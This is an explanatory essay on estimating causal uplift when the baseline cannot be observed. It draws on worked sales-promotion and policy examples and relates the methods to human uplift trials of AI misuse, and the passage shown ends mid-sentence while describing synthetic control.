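# Estimating uplift against an unobserved baseline, from sales incentives to AI misuse trials

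## What uplift is and why its baseline cannot be observed

Uplift is the change an intervention causes in an outcome. It equals the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome the same people would have had without it, and it can be positive, zero or negative. Marketing analysts use the word for the extra purchases that an advertisement or discount brings in. People who evaluate AI systems use it for the extra ability that a model gives its users.

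A firm that pays its sales staff a bonus for one quarter knows afterwards what it sold and what the bonus cost. To know how much the bonus gained, it also needs to know what the same staff would have sold that quarter without it. Nobody can observe that figure, because the staff did get the bonus. The firm could use last year's sales as a substitute, or the sales of a branch that had no bonus, but either might be a good substitute or a terrible one.

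The same comparison applies to AI misuse, with a model in place of the bonus and a would-be attacker in place of the sales staff. If someone with no scientific training spends a month with a chatbot and makes some progress towards a dangerous goal, the uplift is how much further they got than they would have in that month with a search engine and a library. It is zero if they would have got just as far without the model, however alarming the chat log looks. The same log could come from someone who would otherwise have given up in the first week, in which case nearly all of the progress counts as uplift.

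Governments and AI developers increasingly rely on human uplift studies. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines these as studies that measure how far access to an AI system shifts people's performance "relative to a counterfactual". Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such studies. Seven of the 16 studies that came up in the interviews dealt with worst-case misuse by an attacker.

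### Two outcomes, one of them missing

In the standard notation, every unit (a salesperson, a patient, a chatbot user) has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the unit receives the intervention, or "treatment", and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean of that difference over a whole population, where E stands for an average. The average effect on the treated is the mean over only those who received the treatment. The two averages can differ. A firm needs the average effect on the treated to judge whether last quarter's bonus paid for itself, but it needs the average treatment effect to decide whether to extend the bonus to everyone.

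The idea started in farming, with Jerzy Splawa-Neyman's *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1923, English translation 1990). Neyman wanted to compare crop varieties sown on the plots of a single field. He imagined one urn per variety, containing a ball for each plot marked with the yield that variety would give there. Drawing a ball from one urn removes the balls for the same plot from all the others, because a farmer who has sown a plot with one variety can't also find out what another would have yielded there that season.

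Half a century later Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended the same reasoning beyond designed experiments. He advised randomizing whenever possible, but held that carefully controlled non-randomized data are a reasonable and often necessary alternative. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the obstacle the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of the treatment on that unit. For example, a fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic course takes the final test once, so nobody can observe what the child would have scored after the old course.

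Collecting more data does not solve this problem. Scott Cunningham points out in the textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* that a dataset of any size is missing half of the potential outcomes, because only one of the two can be observed for each unit.

Holland argues that when people flick a switch and credit it for the light coming on, they are assuming that the light would otherwise have stayed off. They would be less sure of this if the bulb had been flickering all evening. He calls relying on such assumptions the scientific solution. One version assumes that a unit behaves the same from one moment to the next and that the first trial doesn't affect the second. Another assumes that two units are effectively identical. These assumptions are often believable for laboratory equipment, but usually not for people learning a task, because someone who has attempted the task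 without a model brings what they learned to the attempt with one.

Holland's other approach is statistical. It estimates the average effect instead of the effect on an individual, using some units to show what happens with the treatment and others to show what happens without it. Holland notes that where effects vary a lot from unit to unit, even a careful estimate of the average may be irrelevant to the particular unit someone cares about. An average gain of two points could mean that everyone improved by two, or that one person in ten improved by twenty and the rest not at all. For misuse, the second case may be much more worrying.

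Splawa-Neyman had already faced a version of this problem. His formula for the error in a comparison of two varieties contained the correlation between their yields on the same plot, which could not be measured because each plot grew only one variety. He told readers to assume a perfect correlation and accept that they might overstate the error.

### Selection bias

What an analyst can always calculate is the gap between people who had the treatment and people who did not. Write T = 1 for the first group and T = 0 for the second. The observed gap is then

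E[Y(1) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0],

where the bar means "among those with". Subtract the quantity E[Y(0) | T = 1] and add it straight back. This is the average that the treated group would have had without treatment. The total stays the same, and the terms regroup:

observed gap = {E[Y(1) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 1]} + {E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0]}.

The first bracket is the average effect on the treated. The second is selection bias, the difference that would have existed between the two groups even if nobody had been treated. The identity is arithmetic and holds for any data. Holland's version has the average effect over the whole population in the first bracket, which requires assuming that the treatment adds the same amount to every unit.

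The table gives the sales each of four salespeople would make with and without a bonus, though no real firm could know both. The bonus scheme is optional, and the two strongest sellers join.

| Salesperson | Sales without bonus, Y(0) | Sales with bonus, Y(1) | Effect | Joins? | Sales the firm sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 2 | yes | 12 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 1 | yes | 9 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 3 | no | 5 |
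| D | 3 | 5 | 2 | no | 3 |

The firm sees an average of 10.5 among those with the bonus and 4 among those without, a gap of 6.5. But A and B would have averaged 9 with no bonus, so the effect on them is 1.5. The remaining 5 is selection bias, the difference between the average of 9 that A and B would have sold anyway and the average of 4 that C and D sold. The firm has overestimated the bonus's effect by a factor of more than four.

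The figure of 1.5 is the average effect for the treated only. C and D, who stayed out, would have gained 2.5 on average, so the average effect over all four is 2. Cunningham accounts for this difference by splitting the gap into three parts: the average effect over everyone, the selection bias, and a term for the treated responding differently from the rest. The third term is the untreated share of the population times the difference between the two groups' average effects. Here the parts add up to the same gap as before, 2 + 5 + 0.5 × (1.5 − 2.5) = 6.5.

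If C and D had joined instead, the bonus group would have averaged 6.5 against 9 for the others. The raw comparison would have made the bonus look harmful, even though it raises everyone's sales. Cunningham gives a medical example with ten invented patients. Their doctor knows how long each will live with and without a ventilator, and ventilates only those it helps. Across all ten patients, ventilators would add an average of 0.6 years of life. Yet the ventilated patients live an average of 0.4 years less than the others, because the doctor put the sickest people on ventilators. Sensible choices can therefore bias the comparison without anybody making a mistake.

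The error from using the wrong baseline can also be enormous. Cunningham describes a study by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis of eBay's return on search-engine advertising. A simple regression put the return at 4,173%. Adjusting for differences between dates and between regional markets lowered the estimate to 1,632%. eBay then suspended the ads for a randomly chosen 30% of its US traffic for 60 days, and the estimated return was −63%, with a range from −124% to −3%. Most of the people who arrived through the ads would have reached eBay anyway.

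Comparing people who already use an AI model with people who do not introduces the same bias. Those who took it up may have been more skilled or more determined to begin with, so the difference between the groups can include the effects of skill and determination as well as the model's. The size of the bias cannot be calculated from the data because it depends on E[Y(0) | T = 1], the baseline that is never observed. Methods for estimating uplift differ mainly in how they make up for that missing baseline. Random assignment, for instance, makes the bias zero on average, even if nobody knows what would have caused it.

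### Two assumptions that most methods share

The sales table gives each person a single number for sales with the bonus and a single number for sales without it. This relies on what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption, which has two parts.

An uplift estimate assumes, among other things, that the treatment comes in a single version. If one manager pays a bonus monthly in cash and another pays it as a voucher at Christmas, "the bonus" refers to two treatments, and an average over them describes neither. Cunningham's example is a drug trial in which some patients receive 10 milligrams and others 1,000. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, a medical statistics paper, describes this as comparing different treatments under one label. The same problem can arise in AI trials because a developer can change the model while a trial is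 running.

According to *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, an epidemiology paper, the assumption also requires that a treatment have the same effect however a person came to receive it. An AI model that researchers give to a paid volunteer may not have the same effect as it would for someone who sought it out for a purpose.

The other part is that one unit's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Cunningham illustrates how this can fail with two people and a vaccine. Judy's health is 10 if she is vaccinated. If she isn't, her health is 2 when Frank is also unvaccinated and 8 when he is vaccinated. The vaccine therefore has no single effect on Judy, since it raises her health by 8 if Frank is unvaccinated but by only 2 if he is vaccinated.

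Suppose that A and B in the sales office make their three extra sales by taking customers from C and D. The bonus then adds nothing to the firm's total, which stays at 26. But C and D now average 2.5 sales instead of 4, so the observed gap grows from 6.5 to 8. The more of the extra sales come from C and D, the more effective the bonus appears. In AI trials, interference tends to have the opposite effect. If people in the group without the model get its answers from friends who have it, the two groups' results become more alike and the uplift looks smaller than it is.

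Whether these assumptions hold is part of a broader question about what researchers can conclude from a study, which they divide into kinds of validity. Internal validity means that the difference a study found is an effect of the treatment on its participants. External validity means that the effect carries over to other people, places and times, such as from student volunteers to actual attackers. Construct validity means that the treatment, the comparison and the measurements correspond to what the researchers wanted to study, so that a written quiz, for example, reflects the ability to carry out the work. Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity as logically prior to the question of cause, which seems right, because even a flawless estimate is of little use if it is of an effect on the wrong thing.

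### One result, three numbers

In many studies, people either complete the task or fail, so the result is a pair of success rates. There are several ways to combine the two rates into one number, and they can leave very different impressions.

*Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, a guide for global health researchers, uses a trial of subsidies for malaria tests as an example. Among people with a fever, 73.8% took a test with the subsidy, compared with 51% without it. Statisticians use "risk" to mean the probability of any outcome, good or bad. The risk difference is one rate minus the other, or 22.8 percentage points, and the risk ratio is one rate divided by the other, or 1.45. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of taking a test were about 2.82 with the subsidy and 1.04 without it, so the odds ratio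 is 2.7. Reading this as "2.7 times as likely" would greatly overstate the difference, because people with the subsidy were only 1.45 times as likely to take a test.

Odds ratios always look more extreme than risk ratios (*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*), and the gap is large when the outcome is common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives an example from a trial of two ways to state a drug's concentration on its label. With one format, 11 of 14 doctors made a dosing error, compared with 3 of 14 with the other. The published odds ratio was 13.4, but the risk ratio was 3.7.

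Risk ratios don't show the starting success rate. *What's the Risk* contrasts a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with a rise from 45% to 90%. Both are a doubling, but the first adds one success per thousand people and the second adds 450. In misuse trials, few people without the model may succeed at all. If none do, the risk ratio is undefined, though the difference between the two rates can still be calculated. A small difference can still be serious, since one extra success in a thousand attempts could be intolerable if that success is a catastrophe. It is safest to report both success rates so that readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

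### What people mean by "uplift"

Some writers use "uplift" to mean something other than the quantity defined above. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026) reviewed the competing usages in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Academic writers, including those who apply uplift methods to marketing, use the term interchangeably with "treatment effect", "incremental impact" or "gain". The research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute described uplift studies as examining how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic uses the term similarly, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Gipiškis and colleagues found no methodological definition for its usage. OpenAI seldom used the term, and when it did,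 it meant the improvement of one model version over another, not a change in human performance.

Their main complaint is that studies define and measure different things, so policymakers cannot combine the findings. They also object that "uplift" implies an improvement, whereas a treatment effect can be zero or negative. They prefer "AI evaluation RCT" (randomized controlled trial). Paskov and colleagues agree that "uplift" is a misnomer, since some trials have found no improvement from AI access, but they keep it because the field has settled on it.

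Differences in the baseline are probably a bigger problem than the direction the word "uplift" implies. Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and uses of "uplift" differ in what that other cause is. RAND's baseline is the same person without the AI, while OpenAI's was the previous year's model. A new model could improve greatly on its predecessor and still add nothing to what a competent person can do with a search engine, and both findings would be described in terms of "uplift".

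## Baselines forecast from past data

Analysts can estimate the missing baseline by forecasting it from data from before the intervention. A shop that sold about 100 jars of coffee a week before a discount can assume it would have kept selling about 100 without the discount, and count any sales above that as uplift. This method requires no comparison group, so analysts can use it even when an intervention reaches everyone at once, as a national price cut does.

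Makers of packaged goods rely on such forecasts because they spend so much on promotions. Neslin and van Heerde (2008), in *Promotion Dynamics*, put promotions at roughly 75% of US manufacturers' marketing spending between 1997 and 2007. They also cite earlier research in which a temporary price cut of 20% raised sales by an average of 73%. How much of that increase the manufacturer really gains depends on the baseline and on what happens in the weeks before and after the cut.

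### From sales history to a baseline

The analyst first collects past sales, ideally for each store and week, along with prices and a record of every promotion. After removing abnormal weeks, such as those with a discount or a stock shortage, the analyst fits a model of trend, season and price to the remaining weeks. The analyst then uses the model to forecast sales in the promoted weeks and subtracts the forecast from actual sales.

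Some influences on sales have to stay in the baseline. Blattberg, Kim and Ye, in *Defining Baseline Sales In a Competitive Environment*, distinguish between removing an activity and controlling for it. The analyst removes a coupon or a special display by setting it to zero. Setting the regular shelf price to zero would make no sense, so the analyst controls for it by holding it at its actual level that week. Blattberg and colleagues treat media advertising, distribution and competitors' behaviour the same way.

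Suppose the forecast for the coffee is 100 jars a week. The shop sells 150 in each of two discounted weeks, then 80 in each of the next two because customers still have coffee at home.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 150 | 150 | 80 | 80 | 460 |
| Lift if the baseline is 100 | 50 | 50 | −20 | −20 | 60 |
| Lift if the baseline is 110 | 40 | 40 | −30 | −30 | 20 |

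The gross lift, which counts only the discounted weeks, is 100 jars. The net lift over all four weeks is 60. If the right baseline was 110, a 10% error, the net lift falls by two thirds, to 20, while the gross lift falls by only a fifth, to 80. At a baseline of 115, the net lift is zero.

Choosing how many weeks to count is hard because a short window leaves out the sales slump after a discount, while a long one adds up the baseline's error over more weeks.

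### Three systems for measuring promotions

Abraham and Lodish (1987), in *Promoter*, described an automated system for evaluating trade promotions, which are discounts that manufacturers offer to retailers. Abraham worked at Information Resources, a market research company. PROMOTER takes in factory shipments, withdrawals from warehouses or sales recorded by store scanners, and it contains rules for recognising and adjusting irregular data. Van Heerde and Neslin, in a handbook chapter on sales promotion models, give its basic equation as

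S<sub>t</sub> = B<sub>t</sub> + P<sub>t</sub> + E<sub>t</sub>,

where S is sales in period t, B is the baseline, P is the effect of any promotion and E is noise. The system estimates B by extending the level of sales in normal periods across the promoted ones.

Blattberg and colleagues built a simplified version of the system. It drops the promoted weeks and averages about six of the remaining weeks, centred on the week being estimated. Because it uses sales from both before and after the promotion, it is closer to filling a gap than to forecasting. The full system repeats its calculation several times and can allow for trend and season.

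The missing outcome also makes such a baseline hard to test. As partial validation, *Promoter* presents the three real cases its authors had in which a company discontinued a promotion. Once a promotion stops, an analyst can compare the forecast with actual unpromoted sales. But three cases are very few, and a company might drop a promotion for a reason that also affects sales, such as a product going out of fashion.

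Scan\*Pro, from the research company Nielsen, takes in weekly data from individual stores. For each brand and its competitors it needs the current price, the regular price, and whether the store advertised the brand, put it on special display or did both. Van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink (2002), in *How Promotions Work*, set out the model. Without the terms for competing brands, it is

sales = store level × week multiplier × (price ÷ regular price)<sup>e</sup> × support multiplier.

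The exponent e is the price elasticity, which describes how strongly sales respond to a discount. The support multiplier covers displays and advertisements, and equals 1 when there are none. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so analysts can estimate all the parts with an ordinary regression.

The baseline is the store level times the week multiplier, since the other two terms equal 1 when the brand has no promotion. If the store level is 100, the week multiplier is 1.1 and the elasticity is −3, a 20% discount with no display multiplies sales by 0.8<sup>−3</sup>, or about 1.95. The model then predicts sales of 215, of which 110 are baseline and 105 are lift.

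Researchers have tested Scan\*Pro mainly on how well it forecasts sales. Van Heerde and colleagues report that a model of individual stores, with separate parameters for each retail chain, gave better forecasts than models of chain or market totals. A later version estimated the shape of the response to discounts from the data, which reduced the mean squared forecast error by an average of 12.7% across three product categories.

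A model can forecast total sales correctly and still divide them wrongly between baseline and promotion. If a company always runs television advertisements in the weeks when it cuts prices, a model that omits the advertisements will attribute their effect to the price cuts. Van Heerde and colleagues explain that forecast errors are unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake until the company changes its habits.

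PromotionScan is a successor to PROMOTER that uses store scanner data. Abraham and Lodish (1993), in *An Implemented System for Improving Promotion Productivity Using Store Scanner Data*, used it to estimate "normal" sales for each store and week. They defined the baseline as what an item would have sold without its own promotion but with competitors' marketing unchanged. They reported validation results and practical applications.

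Jetta and Rengifo (2009), in *Improved Baseline Sales*, complain that baselines from both Scan\*Pro and PromotionScan contain "phantom spikes", which are jumps in estimated unpromoted sales in exactly the weeks when a promotion runs. These spikes make the baseline too high and the lift too low. One likely cause in Scan\*Pro is the week multiplier. If every store in the data runs the promotion in the same week, the model cannot separate the promotion's effect from the week's, and part of the lift can end up in the baseline. Jetta and Rengifo note that most chains run advertisements and price cuts in all their stores at once.

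One paper proposes that a good baseline should vary little from week to week and show no correlation with promotions. Its model reduced weekly volatility by more than 80%. Volatility and correlation with promotions are reasonable warning signs, but their absence doesn't establish accuracy, since a flat line at the wrong height would pass both tests. A true baseline can also rise in promoted weeks, for instance if a shop discounts chocolate just before Easter, when sales would rise anyway.

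Simulation avoids the problem because the researcher knows the true baseline. Blattberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 shoppers and three brands, then compared eight methods of estimating the baseline. When competitors set their promotions independently, the simplified PROMOTER was off by 20% to 24% in a typical week, while a regression that included competitors' discounts was off by 5% to 17%. Some of the errors cancelled out over many weeks, so the simplified PROMOTER's average bias was only 5% or 6%. On the coffee, however, an error less than twice that size removed two thirds of the net lift.

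### Interrupted time series

Researchers who evaluate laws and public policies often use a simpler model, the interrupted time series. It fits one straight line before the intervention and allows the line to change afterwards:

Y<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>t + β<sub>2</sub>D<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>(t − t<sub>0</sub>)D<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>.

Here Y is the outcome at time t, the intervention starts at t<sub>0</sub>, and D is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The baseline is the pre-intervention trend carried forward, β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>t. The coefficient β<sub>2</sub> is the immediate jump, β<sub>3</sub> is the change in slope, and ε is noise. The uplift at any later time t is β<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>(t − t<sub>0</sub>).

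For example, suppose sales start at 100 and grow by 2 a week. A new bonus begins in week 20, when sales jump by 10 and start growing by 3 a week. By week 30 the baseline is 160 and the model's estimate of sales is 180, so the uplift that week is 20.

A forecast baseline is only right if the old trend would have continued, which becomes less certain the further the analyst extends it. Anyone who extends a past trend in AI progress and credits AI tools with any growth above it also assumes this.

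A week with unusually high sales tends to follow another one, so 50 weeks of data contain less information than 50 independent observations. An ordinary regression assumes independent errors and therefore produces intervals that are too narrow.

### CausalImpact and its uncertainty interval

Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, developed a more flexible approach at Google and released it as a software package called CausalImpact. Instead of fixing one straight line, it lets the level and slope of the series drift. A typical version has three equations:

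y<sub>t</sub> = μ<sub>t</sub> + s<sub>t</sub> + w·x<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>

μ<sub>t+1</sub> = μ<sub>t</sub> + g<sub>t</sub> + u<sub>t</sub>

g<sub>t+1</sub> = g<sub>t</sub> + v<sub>t</sub>

In the first equation, the observed outcome y is the sum of an underlying level μ, a seasonal effect s, a weighted combination of control series x, and noise ε. In the second, the level changes each period by the current slope g plus a random step u. In the third, the slope changes each period by a random step v.

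The control series are outcomes that the intervention did not affect, such as sales of the same product in another country. They give the model information from after the intervention. If the whole market shrinks during an advertising campaign, the controls shrink too and lower the baseline. The analyst can supply many candidates, and the model gives each one some probability of having a weight of exactly zero. It then averages over many combinations of controls, so the result doesn't depend on a single set.

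The software computes the uncertainty interval by simulation. It draws thousands of plausible sets of values for the levels, weights and amounts of noise, using only the treated series' history from before the intervention. For each set, it simulates a full path that the outcome could have taken without the intervention and subtracts that path from the observed outcome. The middle 95% of these differences is the credible interval, which accounts for uncertainty about the weights and the choice of controls as well as the random movements of the series. The interval widens as the forecast gets longer because the random steps accumulate.

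Uncertainty in the forecast baseline matters for the choice of window. In one of Brodersen and colleagues' simulated examples, the campaign had a real, lasting effect, but after about five months the baseline had become so uncertain that the interval for the cumulative effect included zero.

A randomized experiment provided a check on CausalImpact. An advertiser ran search advertisements for six weeks in 95 of 190 US market areas, chosen at random within pairs of areas with similar sales volume. The standard experimental analysis found 84,700 extra visits to the advertiser's website. CausalImpact estimated 88,400 using the untreated areas as controls, and 85,900 using only Google searches for terms related to the industry. In the areas without advertisements, CausalImpact found an increase of 2%, with an interval from −6% to 10%, which is consistent with no effect.

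The forecast based on industry searches gave a point estimate close to the experiment's, but it was much less precise. Its range for the increase was 12% to 30%, compared with 19% to 22% for the experiment. Brodersen and colleagues conclude that their method effectively removed the need for the experiment. That seems too strong on the evidence of one campaign, especially since the advertiser had picked the treated areas at random. When areas aren't picked at random, selection bias can return. If a company advertises where it expects sales to grow, the estimate of the campaign's effect will include that growth.

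Small effects are also hard to detect. In simulations with six months of data after the intervention, the method missed a 1% lift about 90% of the time, though it usually detected a lift of 25%.

The interval accounts only for uncertainty that the model includes. Brodersen and colleagues simulated a campaign in which the relationship with the controls suddenly began to drift at a different rate after 90 days, and the estimates became much less reliable. The baseline can also be wrong if the intervention affects the controls, as when an American campaign raises sales in Canada and the baseline is built from Canadian sales.

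### Purchases brought forward

Sales often slump after a promotion, as they did after the coffee discount, because customers who stocked up buy less afterwards. Sales may also dip beforehand, when customers who expect a promotion wait for it. Van Heerde and Neslin describe a study of 30,861 products in 83 stores, in which Macé and Neslin attributed 22% of the extra sales during promotions to later dips and another 11% to earlier ones. About a third of the apparent gain was therefore sales that would otherwise have happened before or after the promotion.

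These dips can inflate the estimate in two ways. An analyst who counts only the promoted weeks leaves out the lost sales. If the analyst also treats the slow weeks as normal when building the baseline, the baseline is too low and the estimate rises further. The dips are easy to miss in store data, and van Heerde and colleagues found them by adding terms for discounts several weeks in the past and future.

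Retailers stock up too, so factory shipments are a poor measure of what shoppers buy. Van Heerde and Neslin describe a hypothetical retailer that normally orders 200 cases each period. When the manufacturer cuts its price from $3 to $2, the retailer orders 1,000 cases and then nothing for three periods. Shipments in the promoted period are 800 cases above the baseline of 200. But the retailer cuts its own price for only one period, when shoppers buy 400 cases instead of 200, so only 200 of the 800 extra cases reflect additional demand.

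A promotion may also take sales from other products in the same shop. In *Decomposing the sales promotion bump with store data*, van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink split the increase in sales into sales taken from other brands, sales taken from other weeks, and growth in the whole product category. Each accounted for roughly a third. A promotion that takes sales from a competing brand can therefore produce a large uplift for the manufacturer but a much smaller one for a retailer that sells both brands.

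In 2009, the US government's car scrappage program, known as "Cash for Clunkers", offered $3,500 or $4,500 to people who traded in an old car for a more efficient new one. It subsidized about 680,000 purchases in July and August. Mian and Sufi (2012) estimated in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* that only about 370,000 of these were extra purchases, and that the other buyers would have bought a car in those two months anyway.

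Mian and Sufi then followed sales for longer and found that by March 2010, seven months after the programme ended, lower sales had almost completely cancelled out the increase. Most of the extra buyers had brought forward a purchase they would soon have made anyway. Depending on the baseline and the window, the same programme could appear to have added 680,000 sales, 370,000 or almost none. Bringing purchases forward can still be useful in a recession, but the benefit is much smaller than that of creating new ones.

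This would have been hard to show with a forecast from national car sales, because the financial crisis had disrupted the earlier trend. Mian and Sufi instead compared cities with many eligible old cars to cities with few.

### Other events and unusual starting points

When the baseline is a forecast, any difference between the actual outcome and the forecast counts as an effect of the intervention. If a competitor runs out of stock during a promotion, sales to the customers who switch are counted as uplift. *Approaches to Promotion Evaluation*, a practitioner's commentary published alongside PROMOTER, lists several "messy" problems in evaluating promotions, including the confounding of different merchandising actions, gaps in company records and promotions that don't go to plan.

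A competing brand's promotion can also affect sales in weeks that seem normal. Blattberg and colleagues imagine a company that promotes its brands A and B in alternate weeks. Brand A sells 1,000 units when it is on promotion and 200 when B is, which suggests a lift of 800. But B's promotion reduces A's sales by 100 units. A would sell 300 if neither brand were on promotion, so its lift over that baseline is 700.

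The right baseline for a brand's promotion depends on how competitors would have behaved without it. A competitor that always matches the brand's discounts would not have run its own promotion either. Blattberg and colleagues argue that a manager planning a year of promotions should use a baseline that allows for this reaction. Abraham and Lodish's baseline, which leaves competitors' actions unchanged, is better suited to judging how well the sales team carried out a single promotion.

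Regression to the mean can make a baseline misleading even when no other factor changes. Suppose a shop's monthly sales vary randomly around 100, and the manager launches a promotion after a bad month of 85. Sales would probably have returned to about 100 anyway. If the manager uses 85 as the baseline, she will attribute a lift of 15 to the promotion even if it had no effect. The same error can occur when a company trains its worst performers of the quarter, since some of them were merely unlucky.

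A longer history helps because it shows that 85 was unusual. Models such as CausalImpact also separate lasting changes in level from temporary noise, so they give a single bad month less weight. But the data may not be enough to tell whether a recent fall is temporary, and managers tend to act when this is hardest to judge.

### When pay depends on the baseline

Sales staff can change the figures an analyst uses for the forecast. If their pay depends on how much they sell in a given quarter, they have a reason to move deals into that quarter.

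Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading vendor of business software timed deals to increase their commissions. Commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more within a quarter, so the same deal could earn a much larger commission in one quarter than in the next. Salespeople also agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they stood to gain from closing. Larkin estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

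Salespeople can make a bonus that adds no sales look successful by delaying sales until it starts. Suppose a team would normally sell 100 units each in June and July, but hears in advance that July sales will earn a bonus. It delays 20 of June's sales until July, so it sells 80 units in June and 120 in July. An analyst who uses June as the baseline finds a lift of 40 units, or 50%, although the two-month total is still 200.

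Managers also have an incentive to lower the baseline if the company judges them on the lift they report, because a lower baseline makes the lift larger. They can lower it by choosing a weak comparison period or by excluding a strong month as abnormal. It is safer for someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result to choose the method and the comparison period before the bonus starts, using sales from before the staff knew about it.

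## Baselines taken from untreated groups

A forecast built only on a shop's own sales history can't account for a recession that starts in the same week as the discount. Shops that offered no discount go through the recession too, so analysts often take the baseline from them, much as Mian and Sufi did with cities. Matching, difference-in-differences and synthetic control all try to remove selection bias from these comparisons, and each relies on a different assumption about the missing outcome.

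### Matching and weighting

Matching pairs each treated person with an untreated person who had the same traits before the intervention, such as experience or past sales. The analyst needs data on those traits and on the later outcome. The estimate is the average difference within pairs:

effect on the treated = average of (Y<sub>i</sub> − Y<sub>m(i)</sub>) over all treated people i,

where m(i) is the person matched to i. Suppose 20 salespeople can choose whether to join a bonus scheme, and most of the experienced ones do.

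| | Joined | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced sellers | 8 people, 12 sales each | 2 people, 10 sales each |
| New sellers | 2 people, 7 sales each | 8 people, 5 sales each |
| Average sales | 11 | 6 |

On average, joiners sold 5 more than sellers who stayed out. But the difference was only 2 among experienced sellers and 2 among new sellers, so matching on experience gives an uplift of 2. The other 3 arose because experienced sellers, who sell more anyway, were more likely to join.

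Weighting gives the same answer without forming pairs. The analyst estimates the propensity score e(x), the probability that someone with traits x receives the treatment, and weights each untreated person by e(x) ÷ (1 − e(x)). Eight of the ten experienced sellers joined, so e(x) is 0.8 for them. Among those who stayed out, each experienced seller gets a weight of 4 and each new seller a weight of 0.25. Their weighted average is 9, which is 2 below the joiners' 11.

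Both procedures assume that among people with the same measured traits, those who joined would have sold as much without the bonus as those who stayed out:

E[Y(0) | T = 1, x] = E[Y(0) | T = 0, x].

Matching on experience assumes that, without the bonus, joiners would have sold as much as non-joiners with the same experience. This is false if the more ambitious sellers joined. Experienced joiners, who sold 12, might have sold 11 without the bonus, so its effect on them would be 1, but the recorded sales would be the same. Similarly, an analyst can match chatbot users to non-users on degrees and exam results, but rarely on determination. Matching also requires non-joiners at each level of experience. If every experienced seller had joined, the data would contain no baseline for them.

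### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences tolerates some traits that nobody measured. It needs the average outcome in a treated and an untreated group, before and after the intervention. The estimate is

uplift = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before).

Suppose one region introduces a sales bonus and its sales rise from 200 to 230, while sales in a region with no bonus rise from 150 to 165. The first region's sales grew by 30 and the second's by 15, so the estimated uplift is 15. This implies a baseline of 215 for the bonus region, which is what it would have sold without the bonus. Subtracting each region's own starting level removes any fixed difference between them, such as the bonus region's higher initial sales.

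But sales without a bonus also grew by 10%. If the bonus region would have grown by that percentage without the bonus, the same data give a baseline of 220 and an uplift of only 10.

The method relies on an assumption that economists call parallel trends. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, write it for two periods, 0 and 1, as

E[Y<sub>1</sub>(0) | T = 1] − E[Y<sub>0</sub>(0) | T = 1] = E[Y<sub>1</sub>(0) | T = 0] − E[Y<sub>0</sub>(0) | T = 0].

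The equation means that, without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Its first term is the treated group's later outcome without treatment, which nobody observes, so no dataset can prove the equation. Whether it holds also depends on how the analyst measures the outcome. The estimated uplift is 15 assuming parallel trends in the number of sales, but 10 assuming parallel trends in the logarithm of sales, where equal steps are equal percentage changes.

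Earlier data can make one version more believable. Suppose that in the previous year the bonus region had risen from 160 to 200 and the other from 120 to 150. Both grew by 25%, but the absolute increases were 40 and 30, so equal percentage growth would look like the better guess. That guess could still be wrong for the following year. If the company introduced the bonus because it saw a slowdown coming in that region, the true baseline would be below 220. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent literature, explains that the method allows for confounding factors only if they have a constant additive effect on the average outcome.

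Roth and Sant'Anna worked out when the choice of scale makes no difference. Essentially, the population must divide into people whose treatment was as good as random and people whose untreated outcomes have a stable distribution over time. Either kind can make up the whole population. This condition is demanding, and data can sometimes refute it.

Roth and Sant'Anna tested whether parallel trends could hold on every scale, using US states that raised their minimum wage. If they did, they would also hold for the share of people at each wage level. Adding the change in the other states' share from 2007 to 2015 to the 2007 share in the states that raised the minimum would then give the share that would have earned that wage in 2015 without the increase. For wages of roughly $5 to $7 an hour, the result was negative, which is impossible for a share. A researcher using those data would therefore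 have to defend one particular scale. Starting from 2010 instead produced no clear contradiction, but that doesn't show that parallel trends hold on every scale.

### Synthetic control

With only one untreated region, the analyst has no choice of comparison. With 40, the choice can decide the result. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, let the data choose a weighted average of untreated regions. If region 1 receives the intervention, the estimate for year t is

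uplift<sub>t</sub> = Y<sub>1t</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>Y<sub>jt</sub>,

where the sum runs over the untreated regions. The weights w<sub>j</sub> can't be negative and must add up to 1, which stops the method from extrapolating beyond the regions it has. The analyst picks them to make the blend resemble the treated region before the intervention, by minimising

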